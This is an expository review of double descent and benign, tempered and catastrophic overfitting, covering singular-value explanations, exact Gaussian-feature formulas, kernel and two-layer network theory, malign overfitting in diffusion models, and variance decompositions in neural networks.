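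The size of the smallest singular value depends on chance. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) considers what happens when one more example brings the data up to the threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 features and 999 mutually perpendicular training inputs, each about 32 units long, the typical length of a random Gaussian input in 1,000 dimensions. A new random input is also about 32 units long, but nearly all of that length lies in directions the other 999 already cover, and only about 1 unit lies in the one remaining direction. The smallest singular value drops from about 32 to roughly 1 or less, and the model has to use this short component to fit any noise in the new label. Real training inputs are not perpendicular, which makes the smallest singular value even smaller.

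The smallest singular value of a large matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers, with n examples and p features, is near |√p − √n|, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law of random-matrix theory. With 100 examples, that is about 2.9 for 50 features, 0.5 for either 90 or 110, and 22 for 1,000. When features far outnumber examples, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the matrix has no small singular values.

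However, a model at the threshold does not always have small singular values. Transtrum and colleagues give the example of the discrete Fourier transform, which fits n waves to n equally spaced measurements and so has as many coefficients as data points. It is one of the most widely used algorithms in science, even on noisy signals. The columns of its matrix are perpendicular and equally long, so its singular values are all equal and it does not amplify noise.

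### Three conditions for a peak

Each factor in the error formula has to be large for the error to spike. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore identify three conditions that must hold together:

- The training inputs vary slightly, but not zero, along some direction.
- New inputs vary substantially along that direction.
- The best model in the family leaves errors on the training labels that line up with that direction.

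They tested these conditions on synthetic data and on three public datasets, covering life expectancy, Californian house prices and diabetes. On all of them, the test error of ordinary linear regression peaked sharply as the number of examples passed the number of features. The researchers then removed one condition at a time by deleting singular values below a cutoff, restricting test inputs to directions in which the training inputs vary substantially, or replacing the labels with the outputs of a linear model so that a perfect linear fit existed. Each change eliminated the peak on every dataset. The algebra of linear regression already implies this, but the experiments also show that ordinary data can meet all three conditions.

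The leftover errors need not be random. A curve in data that someone fits with a straight line is enough.

Engineers meet the same problem when they reconstruct a large system from a few sensors. *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (Klishin, Kutz and Manohar, 2026) reconstructs maps of sea surface temperature at 44,219 locations. It describes each map as a weighted sum of 100 typical patterns and estimates the 100 coefficients from sensor readings, so the coefficients correspond to parameters and the sensors to examples. With about 100 carefully placed sensors, the error jumped to around ten times the normal variability of the temperatures, and with 100 randomly placed sensors it was over a hundred times that variability.

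Klishin and colleagues describe the cause as a "pathological signal" entering an "amplifier". The signal is sensor noise or any temperature variation outside the 100 patterns, and the amplifier is the inversion of a matrix with tiny eigenvalues. Without noise or outside variation, 100 sensors recovered the maps perfectly. Regularizing with a ridge penalty on large coefficients suppressed the spike completely. Early methods in this field commonly used as many sensors as patterns, which these results suggest may be the worst number. Without regularization, about 80 sensors did better than 100.

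### The exact curve for Gaussian features

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive the expected test error for any number of features and examples. Their inputs have D independent standard Gaussian features, of which the model uses p and ignores the rest. Let S_in be the sum of squared true weights for the features in the model, S_out the same sum for the features left out, and σ² the variance of the label noise. The expected squared error on a new label is then

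- for p ≤ n − 2: (S_out + σ²) × (1 + p/(n − p − 1))
- for p from n − 1 to n + 1: infinite
- for p ≥ n + 2: S_in × (1 − n/p) + (S_out + σ²) × (1 + n/(p − n − 1))

S_out appears next to σ² because the features are independent, so the effect on the labels of any feature left out of the model acts just like noise.

The term S_in × (1 − n/p) is the signal that the minimum-norm solution loses. The n training inputs span a random n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional space, and this subspace contains on average a fraction n/p of the squared length of the true weights.

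The fraction n/(p − n − 1) is the average error from fitting noise, in units of the noise variance. Each training input has a component that the other n − 1 inputs do not span, with p − n + 1 independent Gaussian coordinates. The fit uses this component to match the noise in that example's label, which adds error equal to the noise variance divided by the component's squared length. The average of one over a sum of k squared Gaussian coordinates is 1/(k − 2) for k > 2. Here k = p − n + 1, so each example contributes 1/(p − n − 1) and all n contribute n/(p − n − 1). If k is 1 or 2, the sum is close to zero often enough to make the average error infinite, even though any single training set gives a finite error.

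Suppose there are 100 examples and 1,000 features, each contributing 0.01 to a total signal of 10. The noise variance is 0.1, and the model includes p of the features, chosen at random.

| Features in the model | Left-out signal plus noise | Multiplier | Lost signal | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1 | 1 | 0 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 0 | 19.4 |
| 90 | 9.2 | 11 | 0 | 101 |
| 98 | 9.1 | 99 | 0 | 903 |
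| 99 to 101 | 9.1 | infinite | about 0 | infinite |
| 110 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 0.1 | 109 |
| 200 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 500 | 5.1 | 1.25 | 4.0 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 9.0 | 9.1 |

Label noise hardly contributes to this peak. With 90 features, the multiplier acts on 9.2 units of unexplained variation, of which 9.1 are signal from features outside the model. With no label noise, the test error would still be about 100. So at least in linear regression, Nakkiran and colleagues were right that label noise is only one source of the mismatch behind the peak.

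Error rises from the first feature, so the curve has no initial fall. A feature that carries a thousandth of the signal adds more error through variance than it removes by capturing that signal. Belkin, Hsu and Xu call this a degenerate case of double descent, with the classical sweet spot at zero features. They show that error is lowest with all D features whenever the ratio of signal to noise exceeds D/(D − n − 1). Here the ratio is 100, well above the threshold of about 1.11.

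The largest model has the lowest error, but only by a small margin. Always predicting zero gives an error of 10.1, and the model improves on that only when it has more than about 550 features. Even with all 1,000, its error is only 10% below this baseline. A hundred examples span a tenth of the dimensions, so the fit recovers about a tenth of the signal.

These results rely on Gaussian features. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) restates the Gaussian case as a "well-known theorem", but notes that such features are often of little practical use. Some evidence suggests that the exact distribution is not crucial. Hastie and colleagues pass inputs through a layer of random weights and a particular kind of nonlinear function, and prove that the test error matches the Gaussian result in the limit of large n and p.

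### Why more examples can hurt

The same formulas apply if the model stays fixed and the dataset grows. If the model includes all 1,000 features from the worked case, its test error is 9.1 with 100 examples and 5.2 with 500. The error reaches a minimum of about 2.0 at 900 examples, but adding 90 more raises it more than fivefold, to 11.2. By 1,010 examples the error has passed its peak and fallen back to 11.2, and it returns to 2.0 at about 1,050.

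Nakkiran simulated this case with the same number of features and the same signal-to-noise ratio, and the average error over 50 trials closely followed the theoretical curve. Each new example widens the subspace that the training inputs span, so the fit loses less of the signal. But each also adds noise that the fit has to match exactly, with less freedom to do so. Nakkiran calculates that one more example increases the total amplification of noise by an amount inversely proportional to the squared length of the new input's component outside the span of the earlier inputs. With n earlier examples, this squared length averages 1,000 − n, so it averages 100 after 900 examples and 1 after 999.

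As examples accumulate, bias falls while variance rises to a peak. Some of the lost signal counts as variance, because the training inputs determine which part of the signal the fit loses. In the worked case with all 1,000 features and 100 examples, the 9.0 units of lost signal are 8.1 units of squared bias and 0.9 units of variance.

Test error can rise far more when a model omits relevant features. For a model that uses 200 of the 1,000 features, going from 100 to 190 training examples raises the test error from 17 to 179.

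### Whether the second fall goes lower than the first

Error always falls after the peak in these models, but its minimum past the threshold may be higher or lower than its minimum before the threshold. Which is lower depends on how the signal is spread over the features and on the order in which the model adds them.

In the worked case, all features are equally useful and nobody knows which to prefer. Belkin, Hsu and Xu contrast this with "prescient" selection, in which features are added to the model from most to least important. Their example has 40 data points, 100 features, a total signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04, and the squared weight of the j-th feature is proportional to 1/j². By their formula, test error is lowest, at about 0.12, with the best 14 features. It falls again past the threshold but is still about 0.67 with all 100 features, so the old advice to choose a small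 model of the right size is correct here. They associate this case with scientific work, where researchers select features carefully, and the case of many weak features with machine learning.

Hastie and colleagues analyze several other setups in the limit where n and p grow together. In the simplest, the model always includes every relevant feature, so a larger p spreads the same total signal over more features. The lowest error is then always before the threshold. Past the threshold, if the signal is no stronger than the noise, the minimum-norm fit is always worse than predicting zero. If the signal is stronger, error falls after the peak, reaches a second minimum and then rises toward the error of predicting zero.

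They then let larger models capture more of the signal, so that the fraction left out is (1 + p/n)^(−a). A large value of a means that the first few features hold most of the signal. With a signal of 5 and a noise variance of 1, their formula gives these results, not counting the noise in the new labels themselves:

- For a = 5, the lowest error before the threshold is about 2.2 and the lowest after it about 3.5.
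- For a = 1, no model before the threshold beats predicting zero, which has an error of 5. The lowest error after it is about 4.6, with five to six times as many features as examples.

Neural networks often keep improving as they grow, and so does one of these linear models. Its labels depend on a small number of hidden variables, 20 in the simulations, and each observed feature is a noisy measurement of a combination of them. Each extra feature, with its extra parameter, adds information about the same hidden variables, and with enough features the measurement noise averages out. Past the threshold, test error therefore falls steadily and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features per example. The 1,000 features in the worked case are unrelated, so they don't provide repeated measurements of a few variables in this way.

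The link from linear regression to real networks is partly proved. If a network is so wide that training barely changes its weights, its output is approximately linear in those changes. Training in this regime, called lazy training, amounts to linear regression on a fixed set of random features, and gradient descent finds the exact fit with the smallest change in the weights. Ordinary networks also learn their features during training, and Hastie and colleagues warn that this could significantly alter how an exact fit behaves. The derivation therefore proves that the peak exists for linear models and for networks that behave like them, but it is only a likely explanation for the peak in the networks in "Deep Double Descent".

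## When fitting noisy data exactly does no harm, and when it does

Past the interpolation threshold, every model in a family can fit the training data perfectly, so training error can't explain why the larger ones predict better. At each size there are infinitely many exact fits, and test error depends on which one the training procedure returns. A learner's inductive bias is its preference among solutions that fit the data equally well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls it a soft inductive bias if it doesn't rule out any solution.

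### Smoother fits in larger families

Belkin and colleagues explain the second fall in test error by smoothness. In their random-feature models, the minimum-norm solution approaches that of a kernel machine as the number of features grows. The kernel machine's solution has the smallest norm, a measure of how sharply a function varies, of all the functions in its family that pass through the data. A finite set of random features may not be able to represent this solution exactly, but a larger set usually approximates it more closely. Enlarging the family adds both rough and smooth functions, and the minimum-norm rule selects a smooth one.

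They prove a result that supports this preference when labels have no noise. Suppose that a function h* from the kernel machine's family generates the labels of n inputs scattered at random over a d-dimensional cube, and that h is any exact fit from the same family. Then, with high probability, at every point x of the cube

|h(x) − h*(x)| < A e^(−B (n / log n)^(1/d)) × (‖h*‖ + ‖h‖)

where A and B are constants and ‖h‖ is the norm of h. The difference between h and h* is zero at every training input, and a function with a small norm can't rise far between closely spaced zeros. The minimum-norm fit has the best guarantee. Its norm is at most that of h*, because h* is itself an exact fit.

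The guarantee is weak for inputs with many dimensions. With d = 784, as for MNIST digits, increasing n from 100 to 10,000 raises (n / log n)^(1/d) only from 1.004 to 1.009, which barely changes the bound. The theorem also does not cover noisy labels, which do not lie on h*, so a function that fits them exactly must differ from h*.

By averaging many jagged trees, a random forest also produces a smoother fit than any single tree. Neural network training may favor solutions with small norms, a conjecture that Belkin and colleagues say has considerable experimental and some theoretical support.

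### Noise spread over many weak directions

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019), Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out when the minimum-norm solution can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as the best linear rule. They call this benign overfitting.

Their answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Rotate the axes so that the components of an input are uncorrelated, and let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of these components. Now set aside the k strongest directions. Two effective ranks describe how many directions remain, counting very unequal ones for less:

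r_k = (sum of λ_i over i > k) / λ_(k+1)

R_k = (sum of λ_i over i > k)² / (sum of λ_i² over i > k)

If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. If they are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, then r_k is 2 and R_k is about 2.7.

Let k be the smallest number for which r_k is at least b times n, where b is a constant that does not depend on the number of examples or directions. If k is well below n, label noise of variance σ² adds to the test error an amount of order

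σ² × (k/n + n/R_k)

Bartlett and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form that differ only by constant factors. If k is not well below n, or if no such k exists, fitting the noise adds at least a fixed fraction of σ² to the test error.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions with variance 1 and 100,000 weak directions with variance 0.0001. Without the strong directions, both effective ranks are 100,000, or 100 times the number of examples, which is enough if b is at most 100. Then k/n = 10/1,000 = 0.01 and n/R_k = 1,000/100,000 = 0.01. The model fits all 1,000 noisy labels exactly, but the noise adds only about 2% of its variance to the test error, up to the theorem's constants.

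The first term is the classical variance of a regression with ten parameters. The second is the variance added by fitting the noise exactly, and a rough calculation shows why it is so small. The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10. The weak parts of two different inputs are nearly perpendicular, with a dot product of magnitude about 0.03. To absorb an error e in one training label, the fit adds e/10 times the weak part of that input to its weights, which spreads the error over many directions. This moves the prediction at that input by e but the prediction at a new input by only about 0.003e. A thousand such changes with random signs add up to a variance of 1,000 × 0.00001σ², or 0.01σ².

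The weak directions must greatly outnumber the examples. With 10,000 weak directions, the second term would be 0.1, and with about 1,000 the model would be at the interpolation threshold.

The signal must also lie mostly in the strong directions. In this example, the weak directions act like a ridge penalty and shrink the weights on the strong ones by about 1%, which does little harm. But with only 1,000 examples for 100,000 weak directions, the fit would lose about 99% of any signal in the weak directions. The earlier case with 1,000 equally useful features and 100 examples failed for this reason.

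Bartlett and colleagues also show that when the data have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed distribution, overfitting becomes benign as n grows only for a very narrow range of variance patterns. If the k-th variance is 1/(k^α × ln(k+1)^β), overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. If the variances decay more slowly than this, their total is infinite. If α is greater than 1, they decay too quickly and leave too few weak directions to absorb the noise.

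The conditions are much easier to meet if the number of dimensions is finite but grows faster than n. Even if the main variances fall off exponentially, adding a little equal variance in every direction makes overfitting benign, as long as the total added variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues regard this finite-dimensional case as typical and the infinite-dimensional one as unusual.

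These results do not carry over directly to deep networks, even very wide ones that behave like linear models. The theorem assumes that an input's components are independent after the rotation and rescaling, which the features of these networks do not satisfy. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) reports that whether benign overfitting occurs can depend strongly on whether the inputs are Gaussian, for example when the learner minimizes the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of the sum of their squares.

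### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Many proofs of benign overfitting let the number of dimensions grow along with the number of examples. In most practical problems the dimension is fixed. Collecting more photographs, for example, does not add pixels to each one. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, therefore fixed the dimension and studied test error as the number of noisy examples grows without limit. They distinguished three outcomes, which also apply to procedures that do not fit the data exactly.

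| Outcome | Test error with unlimited data | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | the best possible | kernel regression with a ridge penalty, networks stopped early |
| Tempered | worse than the best possible, but finite and better than chance | nearest neighbor, joining the data points with straight lines, networks trained to an exact fit |
| Catastrophic | infinite in regression, no better than chance in classification | a polynomial with as many coefficients as data points, random features at the interpolation threshold |

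Predicting from the single nearest neighbor is a simple case of tempered overfitting. With plenty of data, the closest example is almost identical to the new input, so the only remaining error comes from the noise in its label. This noise adds σ² to the expected squared error, and more data does not reduce that amount.

For kernel regression, Mallinar and colleagues derive how much harm overfitting does from the same kind of variances that Bartlett and colleagues used. If the i-th variance falls as 1/i^α with α above 1, test error without a ridge penalty tends to ασ², of which σ² is unavoidable noise in the new labels. Overfitting is benign when the variances decay very slowly, and appears to be catastrophic when they decay faster than any power. The derivation starts from a formula that physicists obtained by non-rigorous methods, but simulations match its predictions closely.

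For the Laplace kernel, a common choice, α is (d + 1)/d in d dimensions. Exact fitting therefore adds σ²/d to the test error, which is 10% of the noise variance in ten dimensions and 0.1% in a thousand, so tempered overfitting can be almost harmless in high dimensions. α is the same for the kernel that describes infinitely wide networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged.

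The Gaussian kernel is catastrophic without a ridge penalty, although it is the limit of the random Fourier features that did well on MNIST. These findings are compatible because the first applies as the amount of noisy data grows without limit, while Belkin and colleagues used 10,000 digits. In simulations by Mallinar and colleagues, it took more examples for the error to start climbing when the inputs had more dimensions.

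To test deep networks, they trained a wide ResNet to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. When the network fitted every label, more data reduced test error only to a floor. In their classification experiments, this floor rose by roughly one percentage point for each additional percentage point of flipped labels. But when they stopped training early on a task of telling 0 from 1 in pictures of house numbers, test error approached zero as data increased, even with many wrong labels.

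In a simpler experiment, the correct answer was always 1, and each training label was 1 plus random noise. A small network quickly reached nearly the best possible test error. Once its training error fell below the noise variance, it could reduce that error further only by fitting the noise, and its test error rose before leveling off.

On this evidence, fitting noisy labels exactly does increase the test error of ordinary networks, though far less than it does for a model at the interpolation threshold. This is consistent with double descent, since test error can fall far below its peak without reaching the best possible value. Mallinar and colleagues used datasets of moderate size at most, and they leave open whether networks overfit benignly on other tasks.

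### What is proved for two-layer networks

Mathematicians have proved that overfitting is benign for some trained networks, mostly ones with two layers and inputs of very high dimension. In *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (2022), the data form two classes that a flat boundary can separate, and an adversary may corrupt a constant fraction of the training labels. Gradient descent drives the training loss to zero, even on the corrupted labels, yet the network's test error is as low as any method can guarantee. The proof relies on showing that the loss shrinks at roughly the same rate on every example. The weights move far from their starting values, so the result applies outside lazy training. However, Mallinar and colleagues point out that it requires at least roughly as many input dimensions as training examples.

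*Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) gives an explicit bound. Let p be the fraction of flipped labels, μ the signal, σ_p the scale of the noise in the inputs and d their dimension. If n‖μ‖⁴ is at least a constant times σ_p⁴d, the trained network's error is at most

p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴ / (C σ_p⁴ d))

where C is a constant. The test labels contain flips too, so even a perfect classifier would have an error of p. A stronger signal or more examples brings the network's error closer to this limit exponentially fast.

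Such theorems can have demanding conditions. *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss* (2023) proves nearly optimal test error and zero training loss, but only when a parameter γ of the data lies between about √(log n / d) and about 1/n, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. This range exists only if d is at least on the order of n² log n. For 1,000 examples, that is about seven million dimensions, ignoring the theorem's constants.

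Some of these proofs also cover only simple decision rules. The proof in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) applies when the network learns a linear boundary between the classes and leaves the case of curved boundaries open. For regression, *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024) shows that training for a suitable length of time makes both the training error and the excess test error small. Other researchers have extended the theory to transformers and their attention mechanisms, according to the literature review in *When Does ℓ₂-Boosting Overfit Benignly?* (2026). For deep networks trained on photographs, the experiments of Mallinar and colleagues are still better evidence than any of these theorems.

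### Learning a rule and memorizing its exceptions

In the cases so far, fitting wrong labels exactly was at best harmless, but some irregular labels are worth remembering. For example, English speakers can form "jumped" by following a rule, but they have to memorize "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, studied a problem in which a learner needs to both learn a rule and memorize irregular labels.

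The inputs in this model are random Gaussian vectors, each labeled +1 or −1. A hidden linear rule determines the label with probability 1 − ε, and a coin toss determines it with probability ε. Labels set by a coin toss are called facts. The learner cannot tell which labels are facts, so its training data look exactly like data with label noise. The only difference is that the learner is scored on two errors, its error on new inputs labeled by the rule and its error in recalling the facts from the training set.

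A ridge penalty helps a linear model learn the rule but makes it worse at recalling the facts, and no size of penalty makes both errors low. Kernel regression, which corresponds to an infinitely wide network with a fixed random first layer, can do much better because its kernel has a linear part that captures the rule and a nonlinear part that provides room to store the facts.

Let L and N be the strengths of the linear and nonlinear parts. With squared error, the ridge penalty that gives the lowest error on new inputs is

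L × (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − N

or practically zero if this number is negative. The nonlinear part therefore acts as a built-in ridge penalty of size N, much as the many weak directions do in linear regression. If 10% of the labels are facts, the expression in brackets is about 0.94. A kernel with N = 0.94L then needs no explicit penalty, and it recalls every fact while learning the rule as well as any kernel in the class can. With a smaller N, the best penalty is positive and the model forgets some facts. With a larger N, the built-in penalty is already too strong, so the model recalls all the facts but learns the rule less well. More facts require a larger nonlinear part, but the best ratio does not depend on the number of examples.

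When 10% of the examples are facts and there are about 2.2 examples per input dimension, the best kernel has an error of 20.8% on new inputs. No method could get below 20.1%, even if it ignored the facts. The gap matters more with large datasets, because quadrupling the number of examples eventually halves the kernel's error but would cut the ideal method's to a quarter. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can learn at the faster rate while memorizing the facts.

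In a version built from CIFAR-10, the labels for cats and dogs followed a rule, while the labels for cars were random. Kernel regression again faced a trade-off. The kernel setting that gave the lowest error on new cats and dogs differed from the one that worked best when the model had to memorize every car. Deeper networks that learned their own features substantially reduced this trade-off, predicting better while still recalling the car labels. The theory assumes fixed features, so it does not explain how training achieves this.

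### Diffusion models

Fitting the training data exactly does serious harm in diffusion models, which many image generators use. During training, a computer adds random noise to an image, and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. Large diffusion models that train too long reproduce their training images, even though predicting the noise is a regression problem with squared error, and large networks can overfit benignly in other such problems.

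Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*. They trained U-Nets, convolutional networks that compress an image and then expand it again, on 512 to 8,192 grayscale, 32-by-32-pixel photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The networks had between 29,000 and 240 million parameters, and each trained for two million steps.

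Each image came with m fixed patterns of noise, so n images produced n × m noisy training images. Ordinary training draws a new pattern for each image on every pass through the data, so m is roughly the number of passes. For two well-known image models, m is about 2,000.

Urfin and colleagues also derived formulas for a simpler model with a fixed layer of random features. Its test loss falls until the number of features is close to n, then rises to a peak at n × m features. With d pixels, each feature has d adjustable weights and each noisy image supplies d target numbers, so the model has one weight per target number at the peak. The peak in Belkin's experiments on MNIST followed the same rule.

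The U-Nets roughly followed this rule. With 2,048 images of 1,024 pixels each and m = 8, the rule predicts a peak at about 17 million parameters, close to where Urfin and colleagues observed it. After the peak, test loss fell again but settled above its first minimum. This final level was higher when the network was denoising images that contained only a little noise.

The cause is the training objective. Given a noisy face, the ideal prediction averages over all the faces that could lie beneath the noise. But a network can lower its training loss further by averaging over only the n training images. When the noise is light, such a network outputs the training image nearest to the noisy input.

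Urfin and colleagues tested this by adding fresh noise to the training images and measuring the loss on them. Past the threshold, this loss became very small, so the networks could handle new noise patterns on the same images and had not just memorized the old ones. The selection among exact fits that helps in ordinary regression therefore still operated, but it led to a predictor that reproduces the training images. Urfin and colleagues call this malign overfitting.

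Bias and variance reflect the same mechanism. In ordinary regression with noisy labels, a network's test error falls after the peak largely because its variance falls. Variance also fell after the peak in the diffusion models, but squared bias remained high. In the random-feature model, bias starts to grow when the number of features is near n, well before the peak, and then levels off. This bias comes from the training target, not from a lack of flexibility, so a larger network cannot remove it. Small networks trained on artificial data, for which the ideal prediction can be calculated exactly, showed similar curves.

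The number of noise patterns, m, determines whether overfitting is benign. With m = 1, the random-feature model is in the ordinary regression setting, and its test loss after the peak falls below the first minimum. Overfitting already does visible harm at m = 2. As m increases, the peak moves towards larger models, and in the limit only a U-shaped curve remains. Urfin and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which Marion and Wu drew new noise at every step. This limit may explain why Marion and Wu found no peak in test loss as their networks grew.

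Most practical training probably never reaches the peak. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, so with m = 2,000 the rule would put the peak at about 300 billion parameters. Urfin and colleagues do not expect the rule to hold for every network, but this estimate suggests that real diffusion models lie on the rising part of the curve. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) supports a similar conclusion with a general proof. As Urfin and colleagues summarize it, a diffusion model cannot both overfit and generalize well unless the number of training images grows exponentially with their dimension.

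Large networks were still the best choice when training included regularization. In the random-feature model, test loss fell steadily with size once the researchers chose the best ridge penalty for each size. When they stopped each U-Net run at its lowest test loss, the peak disappeared, test loss fell steadily as the networks grew, and the large networks beat every smaller one trained to the end. More noise patterns also helped when training stopped early, but hurt large models trained to an exact fit.

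One measure of image quality, the Fréchet Inception Distance, did not follow this pattern. It compares statistics of generated and real images, and it still rose and fell with network size when early stopping was used. Urfin and colleagues suspect this is because they chose the stopping point by test loss. In one of the affected networks, the distance was still improving after test loss had begun to rise. The distance is also poor at detecting memorization, because a model that copied its training set would score well. The experiments used only one dataset of small images, and the networks were much smaller than the best current generators, so the benefit of large, regularized networks still needs testing at that scale.

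## Variance, training time and the removal of the peak in deep networks

In linear regression, the peak in test error comes mostly from variance, because near the interpolation threshold a slightly different training set gives very different weights. Neural networks have another source of variance, because their training starts from random weights. Their test error can also peak during training, which a theory of model size does not cover. Determining how far the explanation for linear regression applies to neural networks therefore depends partly on experiments.

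### Measured bias and variance

Measuring variance means training the same network on many training sets. Neal, Mittal and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018). For each width they trained 50 networks, each on its own sample drawn with replacement from the original data. Their tasks included MNIST digits, a version with only 100 training digits, and a noisy sine wave with 80 training points. They used no weight penalty and kept training long after the classifiers had fitted every example.

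Both bias and variance fell as the networks widened. On the sine wave, networks of width 15 learned visibly different curves, while those of width 10,000 learned very similar ones. This contradicts the 1992 claim by Geman and two co-authors about network width. According to Neal and colleagues, even Geman's own measurements did not support that claim. The finding for 100 digits, however, depended on choosing the size of the training steps separately for each width. With one step size for all widths, bias no longer fell steadily.

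Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, found that variance rises and then falls as a network gets wider. In their main experiment, they trained ResNet34, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, at widths from 2 to 64 (the standard width is 16). They split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into two random halves, trained a network on each, and estimated the variance as half the squared distance between the two networks' outputs. They then subtracted the variance from the test error to get the squared bias. They did this for three random splits, which gave six networks per width.

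As width increased, squared bias fell steadily, while variance rose to a peak and then fell. The same pattern appeared with two other convolutional architectures, three other image datasets and a different loss function. Estimates from separate portions of the data differed by about 0.6% for bias and 3% for variance. The researchers point out that variance also rises and then falls in the plots of Neal and colleagues, who had remarked only on the fall.

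If squared bias falls while variance rises and then falls, their sum can follow several different curves. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. Each of the last three columns adds the same squared bias to a different amount of variance, first the listed value, then a fifth of it, then ten times it.

| Model size | Squared bias | Variance | Sum | Sum with a fifth of the variance | Sum with ten times the variance |
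|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10.2 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 5.4 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 53 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.6 | 32 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 11.5 |

With the variance as listed, the sum shows double descent. With a smaller variance, it falls steadily, and with a much larger one, it has a single hump. The classical U appears if only models up to size 3 are tested.

Yang and colleagues observed all three shapes of the full test-error curve. For ResNet34 with clean labels, variance was small compared with bias, so test error fell steadily. Giving 10% or 20% of the training examples a random label raised the variance enough to produce double descent. When they trained on 10,000 images with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, test loss rose and then fell. This helps explain why the 2019 experiments in "Deep Double Descent" found a peak for ResNet-18 on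 CIFAR-10 only after adding label noise. Without the noise, a larger fall in bias may have hidden the hump in variance.

Depth behaved differently from width. Deeper networks had lower bias but slightly higher variance, so these results do not show that adding parameters of any kind eventually reduces variance.

Nor does a hump in variance always come from an interpolation threshold. Yang and colleagues analyze a linear network that passes d inputs through p hidden units with fixed random weights, given unlimited data and no label noise. If p is less than d, the network can represent only the part of the true weights that lies in a random p-dimensional subspace. Let γ = p/d, and let the true weights have a squared length of 1. On average, the subspace misses a fraction 1 − γ of that squared length, which is the test error. The average fit is γ times the true weights, so the squared bias is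 (1 − γ)². Subtracting leaves

variance = (1 − γ) − (1 − γ)² = γ(1 − γ)

The variance, all of which comes from the random first layer, is largest when p is half of d, even though test error falls steadily and the examples far outnumber the parameters.

### Which source of randomness makes the peak

Neal and colleagues also split the variance into variance from sampling, which comes from the choice of training data, and variance from optimization, which comes mainly from the random initial weights. They trained 100 networks at each width and, for each training set, averaged the predictions of networks with different initial weights. The variance from sampling was how much this average varied between training sets, and the rest was variance from optimization. In wide networks, the variance from optimization shrank as width increased, while the variance from sampling levelled off.

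Theorists use random-feature models to explain such measurements because the fixed random first layer can stand in for a network's initial weights. These models also let the number of parameters vary independently of the number of inputs, which ordinary linear regression cannot do. In *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020) calculated the test error of such a model in the limit where the numbers of features, inputs and examples grow together. Their method comes from statistical physics and is not rigorous, but simulations with only 200 inputs matched it closely.

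"Double Trouble in Double Descent" splits the error into bias and three kinds of variance, which come from label noise, the random first layer and the sampled inputs. Without a ridge penalty, the variances from label noise and the first layer become infinite when the number of features equals the number of examples. Their decline past that point accounts for the whole second descent. Bias and the variance from sampled inputs are finite at that point and constant beyond it.

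In an earlier exact analysis of the same kind of model, Song Mei and Andrea Montanari found that bias itself becomes infinite at the threshold. The results differ only because the two analyses define bias differently. Mei and Montanari averaged over label noise alone and held the inputs and the random first layer fixed, so their "bias" includes the variance from both.

Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, found a similar ambiguity in how variance is split between sampling and optimization. Suppose a prediction is the product of two numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The training set determines one number and the initial weights determine the other. The prediction has a variance of 1. Its average over initial weights is zero for every training set, so the method of Neal and colleagues would attribute all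 the variance to optimization. Averaging over training sets first would attribute all of it to sampling.

Adlam and Pennington avoid the choice by giving the overlap its own term:

V = V_P + V_D + V_PD

V_P is the variance that remains after averaging over training sets, and V_D is the variance that remains after averaging over initial weights. The interaction term, V_PD, is the rest of the total variance. In the example with two random signs, V_P and V_D are zero and V_PD is 1. In the random-feature model without a ridge penalty, only V_PD becomes infinite at the threshold, and bias never increases with width.

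They then separate the data into inputs and label noise. The interaction between initial weights and inputs becomes infinite even without label noise, which adds another infinite term. So in this model, label noise raises the peak but is not needed to produce it.

This fits the account of the peak as amplified noise. d'Ascoli and colleagues explain that at the threshold the model has to match both the noise in the labels and an error from the nonlinear first layer, neither of which it can represent. This error depends on the layer's random weights, so different first layers amplify different errors. Random weights do not contribute to every peak, however. Linear regression that starts from zero has none, and its peak comes from the data alone.

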